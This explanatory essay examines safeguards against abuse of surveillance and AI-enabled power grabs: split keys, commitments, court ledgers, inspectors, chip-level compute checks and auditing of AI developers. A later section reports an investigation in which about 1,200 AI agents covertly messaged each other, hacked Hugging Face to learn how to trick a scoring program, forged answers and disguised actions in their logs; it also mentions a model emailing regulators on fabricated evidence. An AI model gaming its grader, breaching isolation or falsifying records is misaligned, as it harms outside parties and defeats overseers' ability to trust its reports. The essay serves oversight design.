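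Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance per decade of falling under a tyranny that would last 20 years. If a detector halved that chance but made any tyranny last 100 years, the expected years of tyranny from each decade's risk would rise from 0.4 to 1. To reduce the expected years of tyranny, the detector would have to prevent more than 80 per cent of takeovers. These numbers are invented, but a system that makes tyranny last longer does more good than harm only if it also makes tyranny much rarer.

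Designers could make the system shut down if the government cancelled an election, or let it run only while opposition parties consented. Somebody would still have to judge whether an election was free or an opposition party genuine, and a tyrant would try to appoint that person. Watching only ministries, armies and AI companies wouldn't stop a tyrant from using the system against opponents either, because the officers who might remove a tyrant work in the same places as those who might install one.

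## What could stop the operator from abusing the system?

The operator could run searches that nobody approved, secretly change what the system looks for, use a tool meant for emergencies on thousands of people, or hide what they have done. Each of these abuses has a partial safeguard, but most safeguards require someone outside the operator's control to take part, and a determined government may find ways to replace that person.

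### Unapproved searches

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for spying on a love interest. The law required a judge's approval for the eavesdropping, but the prosecutor kept it going for about a year by forging judges' signatures, according to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018).

A divided key makes approval a technical requirement as well as a legal one. Suppose the key that unlocks a search is the number 7. The method that Apple planned to use for photos can split it among three holders so that any two can recover it. If a computer picks a random slope of 4, the line is

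f(x) = 7 + 4x (modulo 11).

The computer gives f(1) = 0 to a court, f(2) = 4 to a committee of the legislature, and f(3) = 8 to an independent body. As in the Apple example, the key is the height of the line at x = 0. The court and the committee can see that the line rises by 4 between their two points, so at x = 0 it is 4 below the court's 0. That is −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. The court and the independent body see a rise of 8 over two steps, which is also 4 per step, so they get the same key. The committee and the independent body can work it out in the same way.

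A single share reveals nothing about the key. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits the share, so all eleven keys remain equally likely.

Two holders who combined their shares could write down the 7 and reuse it without asking anyone. Well-designed systems prevent this by having each holder do part of the decryption separately, so nobody ever assembles the key. The bank search worked in a similar way, with each agency removing its own layer of encryption.

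Designers also have to choose how many holders must agree. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Holders who must agree | Corrupt holders can approve a search by themselves | Too few holders are available for an urgent search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

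The percentages are invented, but they show why two of three is an attractive compromise. They also depend on corruption in one institution making it no more likely in another. If one party appoints all three holders, the true risk could be close to 10 per cent whichever rule is used.

An episode from 2004 shows how a legal check differs from a technical one. President George W. Bush relied on his attorney general to certify that a secret surveillance programme was lawful. That March the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused. The White House had the president's own lawyer sign instead, and the programme continued. Bush changed it only after Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. If the system had needed Comey's share of a key to run, another official's signature couldn't have replaced it.

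### Secret changes to the target list

Key holders who approve a search for bomb-makers also need to know that the operator won't look for trade unionists instead. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how an agency can prove that it used the approved rule without publishing the rule. The agency starts by making a *cryptographic commitment* to the rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the rule, and the agency can't change it.

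Suppose the number 3 stands for the approved target list. The operator picks a random number, say 5, multiplies 2³ by 3⁵, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 12. A court can later order him to reveal the 3 and the 5, and anyone can check that they give 12. Until then, nobody can tell from the 12 which list he chose, because every other list would also produce it with a suitable random number. For example, list 8 gives 12 with the random number 3. An operator who found that second pair could cheat by claiming that he had committed to list 8. With numbers as large as real systems use, nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

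The agency publishes cryptographic commitments to its rule, the data it searched and the result, along with a zero-knowledge proof that this rule, applied to this data, gives this result. The public can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the result. If the agency commits to the rule before it knows whose data it will search, tailoring the rule to one rival is harder. If it uses the same commitment for everyone, outsiders can see that everyone faced the same rule. If somebody challenges a result, a court can make the agency open the commitments.

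A dishonest operator could also rerun the model until it raises an alarm. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give different verdicts on the same messages. If a rival's innocent messages had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm on each run, an operator who ran the model 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one alarm to show a judge. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all of a program's random choices from one short starting number. The operator commits to part of that number in advance and somebody else supplies the rest, so the operator can't keep trying until it gets the answer it wants.

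In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed checks for hidden lists like the one in Apple's plan. Outside groups can certify that they have approved the list, and anybody can verify the certificate. The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched their pictures.

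A protest movement could use the second check if it feared that the government had added its poster to the list. But it would have to think to ask, and proof about one poster doesn't cover any others. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) warn in *SoK*, a survey of ways to check encrypted messages, that a corrupted list could in effect leave every message unencrypted.

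These checks are much less useful when a language model does the searching. The operator can commit to a model and a question, and an enclave can attest that the search used them. But testers have no list to check for a strike organiser's name, so they can only try many examples and see whom the model flags.

Sometimes the public can't read the law either. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose using similar proofs to show that officials' recorded actions comply with secret rules. Their method would let citizens check that an agency obeys its secret law, but citizens still couldn't tell whether that law lets the agency read their letters.

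### Using a rare tool on thousands of people

An approved search can still do great harm if the operator runs it too often. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* proposes limiting investigators to a fixed number of questions, called a query budget, and letting overseers withdraw permissions after an abuse.

It would be better for the budget to limit how many people the system may identify than how many questions it may answer, because 20 yes-or-no questions can pick out one person from a million. Suppose the limit were 1,000 people a year in the imaginary country of 300 million. The system that flagged 303,000 people there would use up its budget almost immediately, so the operator would have to make it far more accurate or search much smaller groups. The limit would also rule out using the system for mass arrests. It would give prominent dissidents less protection, since 1,000 names might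 cover most of a country's opposition leaders and investigative journalists.

The operator shouldn't keep the count of identifications, because someone who controls a sealed machine may be able to reset its counter to zero by restoring an old copy of its memory. If the key holders keep their own counts, they can refuse to help with any identification beyond the limit of 1,000.

Permission to search could also expire after, say, 90 days unless two key holders renewed it. The operator would then have to keep justifying the searches to them, rather than leaving critics to persuade someone to stop the searches. *Security without Dystopia* suggests time windows for data as well, so that investigators could use recent records to deal with an active threat while older ones stayed sealed. Destroying every copy of the key makes encrypted records unreadable, but it doesn't erase a name that an analyst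 has already written in a notebook.

Expiry dates in law don't reliably end a power, because lawmakers can renew it about as easily as they granted it. The European Union's permission to scan messages lapsed in April 2026, and lawmakers restored it before the end of July.

### Hiding what happened

American judges approve many requests for people's online data in sealed orders, which the public can't see. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. An order meant to be sealed temporarily can stay sealed permanently if the judge who issued it forgets to unseal it. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, complained that people can't appeal orders they never hear about, which leaves judges with "literally no appellate guidance".

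Frankle and colleagues designed a public ledger for these orders. Anyone can read it, and nobody can delete or change an entry.

| Who | What they publish | What the public can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to each order, and the date its secrecy ends | That the order existed by a certain day, and whether the judge later reveals it on time | The target and the contents of the order |
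| Police | A commitment to each request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the request matches an order from a judge | Whose data they asked for |
| Company | A commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof | That the data match the order | The data and the company's name |

With this system, the Brooklyn prosecutor's forgeries would probably have failed, because a company would check the judge's digital signature and look for a matching entry on the ledger before handing anything over.

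The courts could publish totals too. Each judge would split her figure into 12 pieces, each meaningless on its own, and send one to each of 12 appeals courts, which would add up the figures much as the Estonian tax servers did. In a simulation, this took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Harder questions, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, took much longer, but the courts would need to answer them only once or twice a year.

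Even a sealed entry can reveal information. In a district with few entries, a gang might notice that the local judge had just approved some kind of surveillance. Judges could avoid this by posting under the name of a whole region, though the public would then know less about who approved what.

According to MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018), Smith called the design a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea. Cryptography can't stop the police and a company from agreeing to record nothing in the ledger. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to ask for the ledger entries when the police present the data as evidence. That should deter police officers who want a conviction, but it won't deter an operator who wants to blackmail a minister or break up a political party, because he never has to take the data to court.

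Telling people afterwards that somebody searched their data would help fill this gap. American law already requires the government to notify the people named in an ordinary wiretap order, normally within 90 days of the end of the wiretap, although a judge can postpone the notice. Without notice, suing can be almost impossible. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.

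If the system searched the whole population's messages, notifying the people it flagged would be more useful than telling everyone that a machine had read their messages. Each flagged person would be notified a year later unless a court extended the delay. The system could send a sealed notice to one of the key holders at the moment of the flag, so that the operator couldn't later decide to withhold it. Some real plotters would learn from the notices that investigators had noticed them, which is a good reason to let a court extend the delay, but not to let the operator do so alone.

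### Inspectors who can read the files

Proofs can show that records are consistent with each other, but somebody still has to check whether they match what people did. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office does this. Its judges must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister signs them, and its inspectors can examine the intelligence agencies' secret files and question their staff.

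Its most important test concerned MI5, the domestic security service. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, about serious problems in a computer system where it kept intercepted data. MI5 had weak control over who copied the data and when it was deleted. Fulford concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and said it was effectively in "special measures", a term British inspectors use for failing schools. He demanded improvements and examined MI5's new warrant applications more strictly.

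People inside MI5 had known about the problems for years. In January 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had been holding data unlawfully since late 2014 and should have told ministers and the inspectors much sooner, but the tribunal didn't cancel the warrants.

The inspectors acted firmly once they knew about the problem, but they didn't find it themselves, despite having a legal right to see everything. A public ledger might not have revealed it either, because the problem was mostly what happened to the data after it was lawfully intercepted.

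The inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported in 2013 that he had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance in about ten years, several of which involved employees' current or former romantic partners. Some were discovered only because the employee confessed. Twelve is a small number for such a large agency, but nobody can tell how many other cases there were, because finding them depended partly on confessions.

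An inspectorate that can read everything could abuse that access too, so it also needs oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce this risk if inspectors use them for routine checks and open files only when a check fails.

Inspectors need protection from the government as well. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little benefit in the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. That left too few members for the Board to make formal decisions.

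### Should citizens watch the watchers?

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin proposed a different remedy in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought the cameras were inevitable, and that people would be much freer in the second city because officials behave better when the public can see them.

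In May 2020 a 17-year-old, Darnella Frazier, filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first said that Floyd had died after a "medical incident", but her video contradicted them, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. She needed only a phone and the freedom to publish the video, not security clearance or cryptography.

Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that seeing the same things doesn't give people the same power. If a police officer asks for your identity card, seeing his hardly helps you, because only he has the power to arrest. Events in Belarus in 2020 support his point. Opponents of President Alexander Lukashenko identified masked riot police and published their names online, but Lukashenko stayed in power and his police detained tens of thousands of people. The Minneapolis video led to a conviction because prosecutors and a jury could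 act on it.

Brin's second city would also be miserable for anyone with a stigmatised illness or an unpopular religion, since their neighbours could watch them as easily as the police. His argument is stronger if it applies only to people with power. The ledger that Frankle and colleagues designed takes roughly this approach by showing the public what judges and police are doing without revealing whom they are investigating.

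### Ways round all of these safeguards

A proof can show that a court approved a search, but not that the court was right to approve it. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about software, which can follow its specification even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy. Trask and colleagues add that somebody could analyse people's online activity without seeing the data, then use the results to manipulate those people.

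Between 2017 and 2022, Polish agencies used Pegasus, a program that takes over a person's phone, against 578 people, according to figures the next government published. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019. Polish law required a court to approve such surveillance, but judges often had little idea what they were approving, and the agencies didn't disclose in their applications that they would use Pegasus. Such an approval would have looked proper even on a perfect ledger. Key holders therefore need to see the evidence and have enough time and expertise to question it.

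A ruler may also capture several key holders at once. On 1 May 2021 President Bukele's party took control of El Salvador's legislature and, the same day, dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. If the legislature, that court and the attorney general had each held a share of a key, Bukele's allies could have controlled all three shares within hours. An opposition party, a bar association or a foreign court would be harder to capture, but a tyrant can ban an opposition party, and few governments would let a foreign court veto a search for terrorists.

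Parliament can replace the rules in an emergency. After the attacks in Paris in November 2015, France allowed the police to search homes without a judge's approval. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended, parliament had written milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. A divided key would delay the effect of such a change, because the operator would still need the missing shares. But parliament could also require the holders to cooperate and make refusal punishable by prison.

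Finally, a government can avoid the safeguards by building a second system without them. In 1978, the United States created a special court to approve national security wiretaps. After September 11, 2001, President Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without asking that court, which went on approving other wiretaps. A ledger of the court's orders would not have included the new programme. The *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, more than four years after it began, because officials who knew about it had talked to reporters.

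## Can governments and AI developers be watched in the same way?

As AI replaces officials like those who exposed President Bush's wiretapping, fewer people will be left to leak secrets, but AI systems can keep a written record of almost everything their users ask for. Monitoring could therefore cover the heads of state, military leaders and AI executives who are best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup, instead of the public. They are few and well known, and most already answer to a legislature, a court or a board.

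*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in text and leave records that other AI systems can search. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, also published the report on coups by Davidson and colleagues.

Monitoring officials and executives would also raise far fewer false alarms than monitoring the public. Suppose 10,000 of them each make 50 requests to AI systems on 250 days a year, or 125 million requests in all. If a monitor wrongly flagged one request in 100,000, it would raise 1,250 false alarms a year, about five per working day, which a small office could review. If it covered 300 million people who used AI as much, it would raise 37.5 million. Nobody has shown that a monitor can be this accurate, and leaders may be harder to judge than most people.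 Davidson and colleagues note that preparing a coup can look like lawful lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions.

### Secrets and leverage

One objection is that governments and companies have legitimate secrets. A defence ministry's requests could reveal its war plans, and a company's training methods may be worth billions. Developers who fear leaks may also rush to stay ahead and take less care over safety, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

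Davidson and colleagues would publish as much as possible and show the rest to several trusted groups, including many of the company's own employees, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The auditors would check that any redactions were justified. Showing the material to more people increases the number who could leak it, but legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies on similar terms. Often the overseer needs only a narrow answer, like the green or red light that nuclear inspectors get from an information barrier.

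The other objection is that people who watch leaders gain leverage over them. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years, kept files on politicians' private lives, and presidents were reluctant to dismiss him. A record of everything a president asked an AI system could be far more damaging, since it might reveal his illnesses and the terms he would accept in a negotiation. If someone used it to blackmail him, the whole country would suffer.

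This is a good reason not to let any overseer browse the records. Monitoring could cover official systems but not leaders' private accounts. Software could search the sealed records for a short list of acts, such as trying to remove a weapon's safeguards or change whom a model obeys. Reviewers from rival parties would have to agree before anyone opened a file. A leader could still plot on a private computer, but he would need a capable model there, and the official systems that control weapons would still keep records.

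### What the overseers would check

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for how AI may behave, technical checks that it follows them, and power shared widely enough that no small group can drop the rules. They say they are very unsure which rules would work best.

They would put the rules in *model specs*, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and in contracts with governments. Models should obey the law and refuse to help anyone get round an AI project's security or build a secret loyalty into a model. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy from several developers so that one compromised model can't control all their systems.

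Davidson and colleagues say that a government can't alter a contract by itself, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it can demand new terms and drop a supplier who refuses. Legislation would be harder for a president to bypass. Forethought suggests adding rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It says that only a Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could rescind it at any time.

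Forethought also favors "law-following AI", which would put the law above its user's instructions. Someone would have to decide which laws it must follow and how it should judge unclear cases. It would also be little use against a ruler who had changed the law, as El Salvador's legislature did when it allowed unlimited re-election.

*Audits for secret loyalties* need much deeper access than ordinary tests. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Every team with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors should therefore see the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code, with a history of who changed what. The experiment is encouraging, but the auditors knew they were looking for something, and it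 had not been hidden by anyone trying to seize power over a country.

Developers can also make a secret loyalty harder to insert. They could have different teams write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model, and have a second person review all the code. They could also store the finished model's digital fingerprint in several places and regularly check the model against it, though this would catch only changes made after training.

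Forethought's main proposal for oversight is that Congress require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would send suspicious entries to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves national security wiretaps. The companies that supply the models can't easily keep these logs, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. But if the president's staff held the only copy, they could delete it. Another branch of government should therefore hold a sealed copy, or at least cryptographic commitments to the entries, which would expose later changes.

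*Shared access to capable AI* matters because an overseer with a weak model may not find what a stronger one has hidden. Davidson and colleagues would give employees and auditors the systems used for AI research, and give all political parties systems that are good at strategy. They would have several government bodies oversee military systems rather than share those systems widely. Forethought wants to train judges and legislators to use AI, and to build tools for them. It notes that under a recent executive order parts of the US government will get new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, so it's important that the executive isn't the only branch with early access.

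Companies need similar checks because they have their most capable systems before anyone else can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include a company's own use of its AI. They recommend that each company decide in advance who may use its most advanced systems and for what, and that a dedicated board supervise this. The board would need some independence from the chief executive, who is one of the people it has to watch.

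Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that doing so would take time and alert others, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if it happened to be easy. This is plausible for an opportunist, but less reassuring about a leader who already controls the legislature and the courts.

### Checking claims through the chips

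Suppose two rival countries agree not to train a very powerful model in secret. Neither will let the other read its code, but training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than software. O'Gara and colleagues describe four ways the chips could provide evidence or enforce a limit.

*Signed activity reports.* A chip could count the operations it performs and sign the total with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read, much as a secure enclave attests to its code. An outsider would learn how much computing took place without seeing the model or any customer's data. More ambitiously, an enclave could prove that the developer had used or avoided a particular dataset, or had run a particular safety test.

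A developer can mislead with genuine reports by withholding some of them. Suppose developers must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. A developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, for a total of just over 10²⁶. If it hands over reports from only 10,000 of the chips, every signature is valid, but the declared total is a third of the real one.

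*Cluster checks* are meant to prevent this. Each chip would check the identity of the others before exchanging data with them, so an inspector could learn how many had worked together. The chips could also refuse to connect to more than a permitted number of others. But a developer might split the training between several clusters that appear separate and use a few tampered devices to pass results between them. This will get easier as methods for training across distant sites improve.

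*Location checks* rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply. Making it seem nearer is harder, but a private line faster than the ordinary internet could do so if the distance estimate assumes ordinary internet delays.

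*Offline licences* would go beyond providing evidence. A chip would work only with a signed licence for a certain amount of computing, and would slow down or stop once it had used that amount. Each licence would include the chip's ID number and a serial number for the licence itself, so the owner couldn't use it on another chip or use it twice.

| Mechanism | State of the technology in 2025 | How it could centralise control |
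|---|---|---|
| Signed activity reports | Chips already count operations, but owners can reset the counters | Whoever receives the reports learns what rivals are doing |
| Cluster checks | Designs only, with no agreement on which part of the system should enforce them | Whoever sets the limit decides who can train large models |
| Location checks | Methods for locating devices exist, but their accuracy and scale are uncertain | A government could disable chips in places it dislikes |
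| Offline licences | Intel sells licences that unlock some chip functions, but AI licensing is only a proposal | Whoever issues the licences could switch off an opponent's AI |

All four need chips that resist tampering by their owners, and existing enclaves weren't built for that. AI chips also run so hot that they are difficult to seal in a tamper-proof case, and manufacturers keep producing more of them without these features. Location checks seem closest to being used. In December 2025 Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, said it had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers could choose whether to install it.

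O'Gara and colleagues take the danger of centralised control seriously. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have let American agencies listen to encrypted telephone calls. Hardly anyone adopted it. They suggest covering only the chips used in large AI data centres, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. The rules could require several countries to approve any change, and chips could enforce an agreed limit themselves without reporting anything.

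For preventing coups, signed reports that go to several independent recipients look much safer than licences. A president who controlled the licensing office could keep his own chips running and switch off those that courts, newspapers and opposition parties relied on. Even the best reports would show only that somebody had done a large amount of computing in secret. Auditors would still have to examine the resulting model to find out whom it obeyed.

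### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems when the agents, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. The investigation was a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct a concealed plan inside an AI company, although the planners were AI agents rather than people.

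METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had turned a software storage system into a message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible problems. They had already worked out how to forge the answers, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

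OpenAI did not notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and learned three days later that its agents were responsible.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They could request records but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

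OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company responded, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether a removal mattered. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

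METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that other companies might not invite investigators in if it treated OpenAI too harshly, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. That seems right for serious incidents, since a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself says a thorough investigation needs the ability to run all the models involved and to search their training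 data for similar behaviour.

Two of the findings are a problem for overseeing governments through AI logs. The agents tried to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised as something else. These attempts were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable system might hide its actions better. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. Government logs should therefore be stored where the AI systems they describe can't change them, and auditors should search them with another developer's model.

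### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside review was already growing before the attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to go further by embedding outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

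Anthropic acted on this on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the six researchers got company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for the removal of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR has access only because Anthropic chooses to give it.

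OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR had already reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

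The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

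The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September, encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary and does not specify who pays the evaluators, how much they may see or whom they report to. It largely leaves the companies to monitor themselves, and it does not cover how the government uses AI.

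Some developers want binding rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), but that Amodei no longer thinks such laws are enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make those risks worse.

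That list doesn't include a seizure of power by the people who run the company. METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic likewise dealt with misaligned models and automated research. Evaluators with this much access could probably also check a model for secret loyalties and ask how senior executives use the most capable systems, but someone would have to make that part of their job. An agency that can block models would need watching too, since a president could use it against a developer that refused to help him.

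### Should a model refuse, or also report?

An AI model might itself provide some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide now. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how it wants Claude to behave. Claude should never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action depends on secrecy. These criteria go beyond obeying the law, so they could cover a ruler who rewrites a country's constitution. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the company's models should never be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

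These rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not always comply. A plotter can split a plan into tasks that look harmless. He may also have access to a model without the usual restrictions. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to avoid training unrestricted models where possible, and otherwise to log their use and require several people's permission.

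A refusal also leaves the plotter free to try again. Davidson and colleagues propose "AI whistleblowing", in which AI systems would alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. Without this, a general whose model refused might switch to another, and nobody would know that he had asked.

One objection to reporting is that models can be wrong or easy to fool. In a test that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 found fabricated evidence that a fictional drug company had falsified a clinical trial, and emailed regulators about it. A plotter could log in to a rival's account, ask for help with a coup and let the model report the rival. People with honest questions about coups, including officials who want to prevent one, might also stop asking them. Anthropic's constitution says that reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders could be justified in principle, but tells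 Claude to rule it out for now unless authorised, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Anthropic objects to a model deciding for itself whom to tell, while Davidson and colleagues want people to set up a reporting channel in advance. Such a channel seems reasonable for AI that governments, armed forces and AI developers use in their official work. Users would know about it, alerts would go to people in more than one branch of government, and those people would check the records and the user's identity before acting. The channel would be much harder to justify in a public chatbot, where false alarms would affect millions of people who have no means of staging a coup.

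Reporting also works only if someone honest receives the reports. If a president already controlled the committee, the court and the inspectors who received the alerts, he would simply learn from them which of his officials had been asking about coups. A model's refusal to help would still get in his way, unless he could find or train one that obeyed him.
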